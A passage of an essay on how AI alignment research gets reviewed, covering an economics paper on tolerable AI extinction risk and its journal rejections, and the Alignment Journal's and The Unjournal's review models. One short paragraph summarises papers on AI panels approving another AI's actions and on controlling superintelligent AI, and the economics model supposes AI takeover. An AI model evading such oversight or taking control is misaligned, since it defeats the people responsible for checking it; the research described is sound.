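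He also suggested an easier option, which was to put a paper on arXiv, send it to a journal for comments, and then decide whether to finish the process. This would suit authors, but it has a public-good problem of its own. Referees would spend their five hours on papers whose authors might not intend to publish them, and a small field would soon run out of willing referees.

Writing for referees could even make the work less useful. In *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, dynomight tells a deliberately exaggerated story in which authors take ten times longer than they should, cite everyone who might review them, and hide every flaw. Judging by Rice and Manheim's hours, the complaint about time seems only moderately exaggerated. Hiding flaws is more serious, because a paper that conceals its limits is worse for readers than a post that admits them. But authors have a reason to hide a flaw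 only if a referee might reject the paper for it, so a journal could reduce the problem by accepting papers that state their weaknesses clearly.

The case for a formal paper is strongest when the work is nearly finished and the people best able to use or refute it don't read the forum. Both were true of the grokking post. An early idea about agent foundations usually doesn't need a formal paper if its perhaps 30 interested readers all have forum accounts. According to a later assessment of Krueger's post, the field had moved significantly toward his position over two years.

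### Credit without a tenure clock

Economists know roughly who will count their publications and when. An alignment researcher outside a university has shorter deadlines, set by the end of a fellowship, the renewal of a grant or the next job application. These leave much less time for peer review than Lind had.

Suppose a researcher gets a one-year grant and has to apply for the next one after nine months. A journal as slow as *Econometrica* would take 24 months to accept a paper, so even one submitted on the first day wouldn't be accepted in time. A machine learning conference is quicker. ICML's 2025 deadline was at the end of January and the conference was in July, but a researcher whose grant started that February would have had to wait almost a year for the next deadline. The funder will therefore usually have to judge a post or a preprint.

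Economics departments do the same when they hire new PhDs, but only for a few finalists. A funder with a small staff and many applicants can't give everyone that much attention. It will probably rely partly on recommendations and on whether its staff already know an applicant's work, which helps well-connected applicants. Manheim thought that early-career researchers with no PhD would struggle to be taken seriously without a more legible record. Another commenter wrote that in scientific circles, people without publications are shut out of jobs, funding and conferences.

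Byrnes drew a different lesson from the same incentives. He thought grants, jobs and status already came from visible signs of progress rather than from progress, so people were more likely to put too much effort into those signs. He noted that academics constantly complain about colleagues who chase fashionable topics or split one result into several papers. Both worries can be right because they concern different people. A researcher whom funders already trust can get funding without publishing, while one they have never heard of may have to publish more than is good for the research.

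This makes Krueger's proposal risky if "legible" comes to mean "accepted". A one-year grant that required an accepted paper would push researchers towards small, safe projects, much as the Top Five push young economists towards extensions of known results. One commenter noted that thousands of academics already have such incentives and asked what another dozen would add. Someone replied that those thousands aren't paid to work on the right questions. That is true, but the dozen might stop working on those questions if reviewers found them strange. Requiring researchers to post a clear, self-contained preprint would have most of the benefit and less of this risk.

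Counting papers has also become a worse way to judge people now that AI can write much of a paper. Lance Fortnow reported in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a group of theoretical computer science faculty had urged hiring committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Alignment funders could do this with posts as easily as with papers. It takes longer than counting, but a candidate's answers are harder to fake than a publication list.

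### A paper that journals kept refusing

Everyone in the dispute over Krueger's post assumed that authors could publish formally with enough work. Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, found this much harder than expected. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) asked how large a risk of extinction from AI a society should accept in return for much faster economic growth. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad.

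*The Economics of p(doom)* appeared as a working paper in March 2025, and a short summary was also posted on LessWrong. Growiec, a co-author, later wrote there that conference and seminar audiences had received the paper well and raised no serious objections. But by late 2025, journal editors had desk-rejected it seven times. Editors at *Futures*, a journal about the study of the future, said the topic was outside its scope. The eighth submission went to two referees, but that journal also rejected the paper.

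The model concerns "transformative AI", which can do every economically valuable task better than people can. Four things matter for doom: whether such AI arrives (with probability $p_1$), whether it takes over important decisions ($p_2$), whether its goals conflict with human welfare from the start ($p_3$), and, if they don't, whether they go wrong later in a way that nobody can correct ($p_4$). After a takeover, people are safe only if neither of the last two things happens, so

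$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2 \big[1-(1-p_3)(1-p_4)\big]$$

If AI is certain to arrive and take over, and the last two probabilities are each 10%, p(doom) is 19%.

A takeover is also what makes very fast growth possible in the model, because human decisions would otherwise slow everything down. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With one, it might grow by 30%. An imaginary planner who cares about everyone's welfare compares the two futures and discounts later years by 3% a year. The value of consuming $C$ in a given year is

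$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\theta}-1}{1-\theta}$$

where $\theta$ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When $\theta$ is 1, the formula becomes $\log C$, and more consumption always adds something worthwhile. When $\theta$ is above 1, $u$ can never exceed $1/(\theta-1)$, however rich people become. Extinction has a value of zero.

Let $W_0$ be the total value of the future without a takeover and $W_A$ its value with a takeover by AI that stays safe. If unsafe AI kills everyone at once, the planner accepts the gamble only when $(1-p_3)W_A$ is at least $W_0$. The largest tolerable risk is therefore

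$$p_3 = 1 - \frac{W_0}{W_A}$$

With $\theta$ at 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, this comes to 0.28%. The planner accepts certain extinction only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. Even with $\theta$ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

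### A number the referees could have questioned

The 0.28% depends heavily on how rich people are to begin with. The formula measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive, and the results tables imply that people start at about 47,000 times that minimum. At that ratio, someone who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year.

At that level, with $\theta$ at 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the highest $u$ they could reach. AI could add less than half a percent to their welfare, so the planner can't rationally accept even a half-percent risk of losing everything. The low risk tolerance comes almost directly from the starting point. The next table applies the same formula to lower starting points, keeping growth with AI at 30% and the discount rate at 3%. Only the first row comes from the paper.

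| Starting consumption, as a multiple of subsistence | Tolerable risk, θ = 1 | Tolerable risk, θ = 1.5 | Tolerable risk, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,000 | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| 470 | 58% | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| 47 | 68% | 9.1% | 1.2% |

If bare survival costs $1,000 a year, someone who consumes $47,000 starts at 47 times subsistence, and the tolerable risk is about 9%, over 30 times the published figure. That falls within the range of guesses that Growiec and Prettner collect. Leaders of AI companies have put p(doom) at around 10% to 25%, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the risk of extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 at about 8%. A planner would refuse the gamble based on the company leaders' guesses but might narrowly accept it based on the Metaculus figure.

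The result about paying for safety holds up better. With the lower starting point and $\theta$ at 1, the planner would still give up 75% of consumption to remove a 10% risk. But this assumes the money would remove all of the risk. How much the world should spend depends on how much safety each extra dollar buys, which the model leaves out.

### What the referees objected to

Growiec listed three objections that the two referees had made, and none of them concerned the starting point.

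Both referees complained that the probabilities of doom were subjective and lacked empirical support. Growiec replied that they had to be subjective, since measuring them would require past cases of humanity losing control of AI and dying out, and that the argument didn't depend on any particular estimate. He was mostly right about the calculation, which produces a threshold that readers can compare with any estimate. If the threshold is 0.28%, almost everyone who worries about AI at all will have an estimate above it. If it is nearer 9%, the answer depends on which estimate is used, and the referees' objection is much stronger than Growiec allowed.

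One referee also found the definitions of alignment and of correctable AI too abstract and wanted "actionable technical or institutional implementation pathways". This was mostly unfair, as Growiec said, because nobody knows how to align transformative AI, and a paper on how much risk to accept doesn't have to solve that problem. The objection would have been stronger against the claim about spending, which depends on having something useful to spend the money on.

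The third complaint was that an AI takeover is irreversible in the model. Growiec answered with a joke about action heroes, but he could have used the model to answer it. If people could undo half of all bad takeovers and go back to life without transformative AI, the tolerable risk of a bad takeover would roughly double, from 0.28% to 0.56%, and the planner would still be extremely cautious. A referee who asked for this calculation would have improved the paper and made it one paragraph longer.

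The referees raised three points. One mattered more than they showed, and a revision could have dealt with the other two. Growiec wrote that one of the two reports was only four short sentences long. A good forum comment would offer more, and because the referee is anonymous, readers can't judge whether to trust the report.

### Why Growiec still wanted peer review

Growiec nevertheless called peer review the best available tool for keeping research sound. He argued that if journals refuse to discuss transformative AI, people will settle the debate through blog posts, videos and unreviewed papers, where controversy will count for more than logic. The public might also conclude that all economists think such AI will never arrive.

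A commenter asked Growiec whether any evidence could change his mind about this or whether it was a matter of faith. Growiec answered that he thought the two alternatives he knew, working papers and chapters in edited books, were worse than peer review for establishing quality. Nobody checks a working paper before it goes online, and chapter authors often choose their own reviewers. He also wanted a new journal on transformative AI, but only a mainstream one that the big citation indexes would list.

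His comparison omits public review by commenters, although he made it on a forum that offers it. Part of the reason may be that he needed certification. The working paper, *The Economics of p(doom)*, already had readers, with 1,096 downloads shown on its page at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, Prettner's employer. But a ministry can't conclude from downloads or friendly comments that independent economists have checked the argument.

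### Whether the topic was the problem

Growiec blamed the refusals on a reluctance to think about extinction and on editors' preference for data, which AI progress makes obsolete before anyone can publish it. In another comment, Growiec said that reviewers hate unfamiliar models and that editors prefer small changes to established ones.

Seven desk rejections are more than bad luck would explain. Even at 63%, the highest desk rejection rate among the Top Five, only about 4% of papers would be desk rejected seven times in a row if each decision were independent. But the decisions weren't independent, because all seven editors saw much the same paper. They may have disliked the topic, or thought the results were fragile or too close to existing work.

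Such work did exist. In 2024, the Stanford economist Charles "Chad" Jones published *The AI Dilemma*, which weighs growth against extinction using similar methods, in *AER: Insights*, a very good journal. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites it. Jones's paper treats the danger as a single gamble, whereas *The Economics of p(doom)* also considers AI that turns dangerous later. That is a real addition, but an editor could reasonably have thought it too small. Growiec credited Jones with using a stellar reputation to get economists to listen, and that reputation may well have helped. Still, the article shows that the topic alone doesn't rule a paper out.

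Growiec published *Existential risk from transformative AI* (2024) in the journal *Technological and Economic Development of Economy*. A commenter on his complaint had published about ten peer-reviewed papers on transformative AI after many rejections, and found it even harder to publish work on surviving a nuclear winter.

The NBER has also been receptive, but this is weaker evidence about journals, because no journal had to approve the work before economists could read it. RePEc's page for *The Economics of p(doom)* lists a 2025 NBER working paper by Jones on how much to spend on reducing the risk, and a comment on it by Judith Chevalier in an NBER book, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Growiec welcomed the book, but its contributors were invited. The NBER issued another working paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026). In their model,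 once the market is large enough, companies race to build human-level AI even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

Growiec's complaint was therefore too broad, though it may be accurate for economists without Jones's reputation. They can still publish on the subject if they are willing to keep submitting, as Growiec and Prettner did. Growiec now lists their paper as a 2026 article in *Economic Modelling*, free to read, and on 29 May 2026 the two posted the files needed to reproduce its results. The whole process took just over 14 months from the working paper, including the eight rejections. Lind's paper had only one rejection but took 37 months from posting to acceptance.

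A revised manuscript from April 2026 includes thanks to two reviewers and the journal's editor, Angus Chu. It is more thorough than the first version, which used only 1 and 2 as values of $\theta$. The revision adds 0.7 and 1.5, and a case in which the danger rises with consumption but eventually levels off. The extra values show much more clearly how sensitive the answer is to $\theta$. With $\theta$ at 0.7, growth of 30% and a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

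However, the starting consumption of 47,000 remains, and the new material also contains slips. One entry in the table of tolerable risks repeats the 0.169% from the row below, but the formula gives 0.114%. One passage gives the main result as 0.0028%, but the table and the later discussion give 0.28%.

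## The Alignment Journal and The Unjournal

Growiec's eighth submission produced two anonymous reports, one four sentences long. Two new organizations are trying to get more out of reviewers by paying them and publishing what they write. The Alignment Journal accepts or rejects papers on the foundations of alignment. The Unjournal publicly evaluates research, mostly on economics and policy, without accepting or rejecting it. Both review work that anyone can already read, so a slow review doesn't delay access to the results.

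### Why the founders chose a journal

The Alignment Journal grew out of ILIAD, a mathematically oriented alignment conference that about 120 people attended in 2024. Proceedings of ILIAD (2025) acknowledges that reviewing was slow, and its nine papers came out more than eight months after the conference. The organizers had randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

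Machine learning conferences have a milder version of this problem because many of their reviewers are also submitting papers. The journal's founders, led by Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, wanted reviewers from neighbouring fields too. According to *An Alignment Journal*, they also wanted to publish all year and avoid the work of running an event. They accept that a conference deadline makes people work faster, but think it can also make reviews sloppy. They hope to speed up reviewers by paying them, and authors by giving regular awards.

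The Reinforcement Learning Journal soon made a similar choice. On 29 October 2026, it began taking submissions all year, partly so that editors could choose reviewers for their expertise. It keeps its conference, where authors will present papers accepted by a set date, probably around May 2027. The Alignment Journal's founders have left open the possibility of adding a conference later.

To keep the quick, interested readers that forums attract, Proceedings of ILIAD proposes review as a forum discussion that only people with relevant expertise can join. The discussion would stay private while it was going on and end with a public summary.

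### From submission to publication

The journal's rules and published plans give a paper this route:

1. The authors post the paper under their own names on one of the preprint servers that the journal accepts. The Alignment Journal makes exceptions for kinds of paper that the appropriate server doesn't take. A survey like Rice and Manheim's might therefore get in even if arXiv refused it.
2. They submit it in any format, and an editor decides whether to send it to reviewers.
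3. If it passes, the journal lists it publicly, and any researcher can volunteer to review it or nominate someone else. Authors can suggest reviewers too, but editors will usually invite at most one of them.
4. The reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors don't know who is reviewing it. They discuss it in private.
5. If the journal accepts the paper, one reviewer writes a reviewer abstract, and the journal normally reveals all the reviewers' names. Publication is archival, so it rules out other journals and conferences.

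A paper that has already appeared at a workshop or conference is eligible if the authors have extended it substantially. New theorems might be enough, but proofs omitted from the earlier version are not.

When the journal rejects a paper, the reviewers stay anonymous, although the authors may publish the discussion. So reviewers are usually named if they recommend a bad paper, but not if they unfairly get a good one rejected, a danger the founders acknowledge. This gives cautious reviewers a reason to recommend rejection. The reviewer abstract gives them a reason to recommend acceptance, because it brings a bonus and public credit only if the paper gets in. It is hard to guess which incentive is stronger. The journal could weaken the second by also paying for a short summary of each rejected paper, even if only the authors saw it.

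### A reviewer abstract in practice

The founders tried out reviewer abstracts at ODYSSEY, the 2025 ILIAD conference. In one of the papers, Aryeh Brill asks why AI models improve at so many tasks as they get larger. They might be acquiring general skills, or only specialized knowledge about more things. Brill's model divides a fixed capacity between circuits that each help with one task and circuits that help with all of them but use more capacity. According to Brill's own abstract, general capabilities appear abruptly at a certain size and become relatively less important after that.

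Rif A. Saurous, who reviewed the paper, calls the abrupt jump its most important result and potentially a surprising one. But Saurous points out that nothing in the model learns. It calculates the best way to divide up the capacity, and leaves out the training process and how much data is available. The paper doesn't explain why so many general circuits appear at once, and it is unclear which settings of the model are realistic. Someone who read only Brill's abstract might cite the jump as a prediction about real AI systems, but would probably be more careful after reading Saurous's.

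The suggested length is 150 to 500 words, and reviewers are asked not to give an overall verdict. A reviewer who thinks an argument is weak should describe what is wrong with it and let readers judge. Authors can ask for changes, and if they can't agree on the wording with the reviewers and editors, they can withdraw the paper. The founders had worried about conflict over this at ODYSSEY, but there was very little. The journal's website now calls these texts "review summaries".

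### What a review would pay

Before the launch, the founders suggested a starting formula for paying reviewers. For a paper of $p$ pages, not counting appendices, a reviewer would receive, in dollars,

$$m(100+20p) + 100w + 300a$$

Here $m$ is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one, and $w$ is how many weeks before a four-week deadline the reviewer submits the report. The value of $a$ is 1 if the reviewer also writes the reviewer abstract and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for two reviews of a 20-page paper.

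| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
| Extra for quality | – | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

The same two reviewers would have earned a third as much at ODYSSEY, which paid $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the abstract. The founders put the cost at about $850 a paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each plus one abstract. An average of $300 means about half the reviews counted as excellent, which suggests that either the reviewers were very good or the editors rated them generously.

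A paper with the two reviews in the table would cost the journal $2,100. The founders consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable, since they estimate that a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. But the journal also has to pay for reviews of papers it rejects, so if it rejected half of the papers it reviewed, it would spend about $6,000 on reviewers for each one it published.

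This is good pay for reviewers by academic standards. If a standard review takes five hours, as in economics, $600 is $120 an hour. Hadavand and colleagues valued a referee's hour at $35. But checking a 20-page mathematical paper could easily take longer than five hours.

The speed bonus may reward the wrong stage. It pays extra only for an early first report, but at ODYSSEY the first reports arrived promptly, and reviewers were slow to respond again after the conference. The founders noticed this and wondered about tying pay to the whole discussion, but they couldn't tell how much of the early promptness came from the conference deadline.

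### Whether a month is realistic

The founders hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, though they didn't expect to be that fast at the start. A reviewer who reports at the four-week deadline would use up nearly the whole month. Suppose an editor finds two reviewers in one week, and both report two weeks later, earning speed bonuses of $200 each. That leaves a little over a week for the authors to revise the paper, the reviewers to reply and one reviewer to write the abstract.

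Papers at *Econometrica* have recently spent an average of 15 months with their authors for revision. Economics papers are longer than alignment papers and their referees ask for more, but a month still seems possible only for papers that need very little revision. A journal that insisted on a month would be close to the yes-or-no option at *Economic Inquiry*. Two months, the target for the ODYSSEY proceedings, would be very fast.

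### Which forum posts have a chance

The Alignment Journal is for papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim. Papers also have to be correct, improve our understanding of AI systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. They don't have to be new in the usual sense, so a good synthesis of existing work can qualify.

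The table applies the journal's scope and its list of common desk rejections to the kinds of post that appear on alignment forums.

| Kind of post | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| A theorem, counterexample or precise conceptual argument | In scope |
| An attempt to formalize an idea that failed for a clear reason | In scope |
| What someone found inside a particular model | Desk rejection, unless it makes a formal claim about what such findings can establish |
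| A test of what models can do or tend to do | Desk rejection, unless it comes with a conceptual advance |
| A new benchmark or dataset | Desk rejection |
| A training method that simply works better | Desk rejection |
| A research agenda or position essay | Desk rejection, unless its technical or conceptual content is strong |
| A summary of other people's work | Desk rejection, unless it offers a deep synthesis |
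| AI governance or the effects of AI on society | Unlikely to get a review for now |

Of the posts that became papers, those on updateless decision theory fit best, since the journal lists decision theory and agent foundations among its topics. The paper on kinds of Goodhart's law probably fits too. The journal might reject the grokking post as a report on one small network, so its authors would have to stress their broader claim about measuring progress during training. It is harder to tell whether the emergent misalignment paper fits, because the journal welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems but turns away tests of model behavior that lack a theoretical or conceptual advance.

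The journal therefore offers a second tier for only part of the field. The founders chose this limit because they think machine learning conferences already serve experimental work better than theory. According to Proceedings of ILIAD, for example, existing venues can review almost all interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside models.

The journal may also disappoint some theorists. Before the launch, a commenter argued that the main questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy. A founder replied that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new technical journal. The published scope includes moral philosophy, but conceptual arguments have to be "precise enough to be wrong".

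### The journal's record so far

The Alignment Journal opened to everyone on 22 October 2026, as planned. That day, its home page listed four papers under review and none published, so there was no evidence yet of how long its reviews take.

One of the four papers is about when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions, even if no single reviewer shares the user's goals. Suppose the panel approves an action as long as no more than $k$ reviewers object. The paper shows that this rule is safe exactly when, after removing any $k$ reviewers, anything good for all the remaining reviewers must also be good for the user.

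The second paper studies what happens when an AI pursues a slightly wrong version of human values too hard. The third proves that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its surroundings. The last reviews 23 proposed ways to control a superintelligent AI and focuses on their limits, so a survey can evidently pass editorial screening.

Each paper's entry also shows how many reviewers it has. Altogether, three of nine places were filled. The survey had two of its three reviewers, and another paper had one of two. The other two papers, including the one about reviewing panels, each needed two and had none. These numbers would be worrying if the papers had been waiting for months, but the papers may have been posted only days earlier.

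### How the journal plans to use AI

The policy that the Alignment Journal proposed before its launch lets authors and reviewers use AI as they like, but they remain responsible for what they write. Reviewers must tick a box to disclose AI use, and everyone in the discussion can see the disclosure.

The Alignment Journal's own tools would help mainly at the start of the review process. The journal is working on a system that looks for mistakes an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. If the system proves reliable, the journal might use it to return a paper to its authors before any editor sees it and invite them to resubmit after considering the problems.

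AI could also suggest reviewers. Standard software relies heavily on who cites whom, so it can miss the connection between two groups who study the same thing under different names. A language model might detect the overlap, and an editor can ignore a bad suggestion. After reviewers have written their own reports, the journal may also show them a report from Refine, which the American Economic Association's journals have adopted. Refine costs $30 to $50 a paper.

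The founders cite a large trial at the 2026 AAAI conference, where each of 22,977 submissions received one AI review for less than a dollar. In a survey, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures. The AI was especially good at finding technical errors, but it was weaker at judging whether a paper was new or important, and it overemphasized minor points. Only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. Models have improved since then, so these results probably understate what AI reviews can do now.

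A tool that finds errors well but judges importance badly would suit the Alignment Journal's desk review better than its final decisions. The AAAI reviews did poorly on the kind of judgment needed to decide whether a paper is the most valuable thing for someone to read.

### Evaluation without acceptance

The economist David Reinstein announced The Unjournal as a peer-review initiative and stressed that it was "not a publication". It aims to provide credible public feedback that doesn't depend on any journal, starting with economics and other quantitative social science.

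The Unjournal looks for relevant research on any open platform and pays people to evaluate it thoroughly. Anyone can suggest a paper, whether or not they wrote it. According to The Unjournal's *Brief version of call*, the team considers how strong and clear the methods are, how much the topic matters for global priorities, and whether more evaluation would be useful. The Unjournal then publishes the evaluations and ratings, a manager's summary, and any response from the authors. Authors whose papers are evaluated can also win prizes.

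Lind's working paper would have been a plausible candidate for The Unjournal in October 2018. If two evaluators had praised her method, rated the paper well and said they would trust the result more with data from a second city, a transport official could have read their evaluations in 2019. The referee who made the same point about a second city reported to a journal in May 2020, and only Lind and the editor saw the report. Lind could still have sent the paper to journals, because The Unjournal publishes evaluations, not the papers themselves.

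The two organizations differ most in what they do with weak work.

| | Alignment Journal | The Unjournal |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Papers on a preprint server, with some exceptions | Research on any open platform |
| Who starts the process | The authors | The authors, the team or anyone with a suggestion |
| Result | Acceptance or rejection | Evaluations and ratings |
| What readers learn about a weak paper | Usually only that it was under review and never came out | What the evaluators thought was wrong |
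| Publication elsewhere | Not after acceptance | Still possible |

A public evaluation can warn readers of a serious fault in a famous working paper, which a journal's private rejection can't do. But someone has to find an evaluator who can spot the fault. Excellent public ratings for Toner-Rodgers's paper would have made things worse.

The Unjournal's first evaluation covered a paper on resilient foods, which people could still produce after a catastrophe ruined normal harvests. In the comments on *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, Alex Bates, one of the evaluators, called the experience a step above any journal he had reviewed for. That is encouraging, but he took part in the process, and his comment doesn't show whether the evaluation was better. Another commenter asked how rigorous a piece had to be, a question that would also apply to alignment posts. The commenter thought that The Unjournal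 wanted at least the standard of an economics working paper, and that much of the research in its community was shallower or came in odder formats.

### The Unjournal's size, standing and interest in AI

The Unjournal has evaluated enough work to compare people with AI models, but not enough for firm conclusions. The comparison uses roughly 33 to 45 pairs of human and AI evaluations, which suggests a few dozen papers. Ratings from the strongest models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro, agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with each other. The margins of error are wide, though, and the result is less impressive if the human evaluators disagreed a lot. The Unjournal hasn't used AI ratings in its real evaluations. Its policy discourages evaluators from using AI to choose overall ratings but encourages them to run extensive checks.

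In April 2026, The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (2026) discussed whether to cover more technical AI safety without duplicating the Alignment Journal. It also raised the idea of a faster, lighter way to evaluate AI governance work. This would fill a gap, since the Alignment Journal is unlikely to review governance papers for now.

One candidate was *How Well Does RL Scale?*, a post by the philosopher Toby Ord from October 2025. RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ord estimated slopes from companies' charts that didn't show all the numbers, and inferred that this kind of training was very inefficient and near its effective limit. It would be useful for an expert to check each step, and The Unjournal wouldn't need Ord to turn the post into a paper first. But the post was six months old when the team asked whether it was still worth evaluating,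 and claims about the limits of AI training go out of date quickly.

No university department seems to have said publicly that it considers The Unjournal's ratings in hiring or tenure decisions. A committee that counts Top Five articles has no way to include the ratings in its count. They would be more useful to a committee that reads the papers and wants an outside opinion, as Heckman and Moktan recommend. An economist seeking tenure therefore still needs to publish in journals, and can only use an Unjournal evaluation as a supplement. Alignment funders have fewer fixed habits, and might find a public report on an unreviewed paper more useful than news that a journal accepted it.

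### Money and conflicts of interest

The Alignment Journal charges neither authors nor readers, so it depends on donors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for its first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave more money, and NTT Research gave in-kind support. The journal is legally part of Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that also runs a research fellowship, and it expects to become independent later. The Unjournal is also a nonprofit with outside funding, and it has said it might one day charge a sliding fee to cover its costs.

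A commenter asked what the Alignment Journal would do if an AI company offered it money to make tests of AI capabilities more prestigious. One of the founders replied that the money would probably not be worth the risk of bias, and that accepting it would at least require disclosures and strict rules on who handles the company's papers. The founder thought donations from individual employees were more likely and was open to considering them. In the long run, the founders want many different donors, as arXiv has.

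The journal already has ties to AI companies through its editors and advisors. Benjamin Van Roy, one of the eight senior editors, leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Jacob Tsimerman, one of the seven advisors, works on AI safety at OpenAI. A journal in this field could hardly avoid such ties without excluding many experts. Advisors don't normally handle papers, and one may act as an ombudsman for complaints about editors. The founders had not settled their policy on conflicts of interest when they published their plans for the journal.

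Paying reviewers creates conflicts of its own. Editors might overpay their friends, and reviewers might argue about whether their work was excellent. People who review out of duty might also start to see reviewing as a poorly paid job. The founders list these risks themselves and promise to change or scrap the payments if the payments do harm.

### Prestige and the supply of reviewers

A hiring committee learns very little from a new journal's name, and authors who publish in the Alignment Journal give up the chance to publish the same paper somewhere better known. The founders admit that this may put people off. They hope that permanent identifiers for articles, awards for the best papers and a distinguished board will help. Tsimerman, for instance, won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2026.

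The awards would let the journal set a fairly modest bar for acceptance while still recognizing the best work. But editors would choose the winners, and the founders concede that their choices would be less transparent than review and harder to appeal. The awards could end up like the Top Five label, with much of the credit depending on a few editors' taste.

Some authors may also dislike the public list of papers under review, since anyone can see when a paper on it never comes out. The founders answer that several machine learning conferences already make rejections public. The feedback they have received is mixed but mostly favourable.

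Open nominations should help with the shortage of reviewers, and so should paying outsiders who don't yet care about a new journal. But some of the best candidates can't take the money, including most staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the US national laboratories, and foreign students on certain visas. The journal plans to let them give their fee to a charity, which the founders accept is a much weaker incentive.

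### AI-written submissions

One reader of the founders' plans wanted a filter for poor AI-written papers from the start, because such papers are getting easier to produce and harder to spot. The founders replied that they expected to reject them by hand at first, and weren't sure how soon they would need automated tools. They pointed to *Quantum*, a ten-year-old physics journal that waives its fee for anyone who asks and apparently still hasn't been sent large numbers of bad papers. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of those ten years came before AI could write a convincing paper.

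Another commenter suggested that authors put down a deposit, which reviewers would keep if the paper was junk. One of the founders liked the idea but thought it would alarm university administrators. The commenter then proposed asking only independent researchers for a deposit, which would burden the people who most need an open journal.

The preprint rule gives the Alignment Journal some protection, because arXiv's moderators will already have looked at many of the papers. But the journal pays for reviews, so at $2,100 for the two reviews in the earlier example, ten worthless papers that got past the editors would cost it $21,000. They would also waste the time of reviewers, who might not agree to help again.
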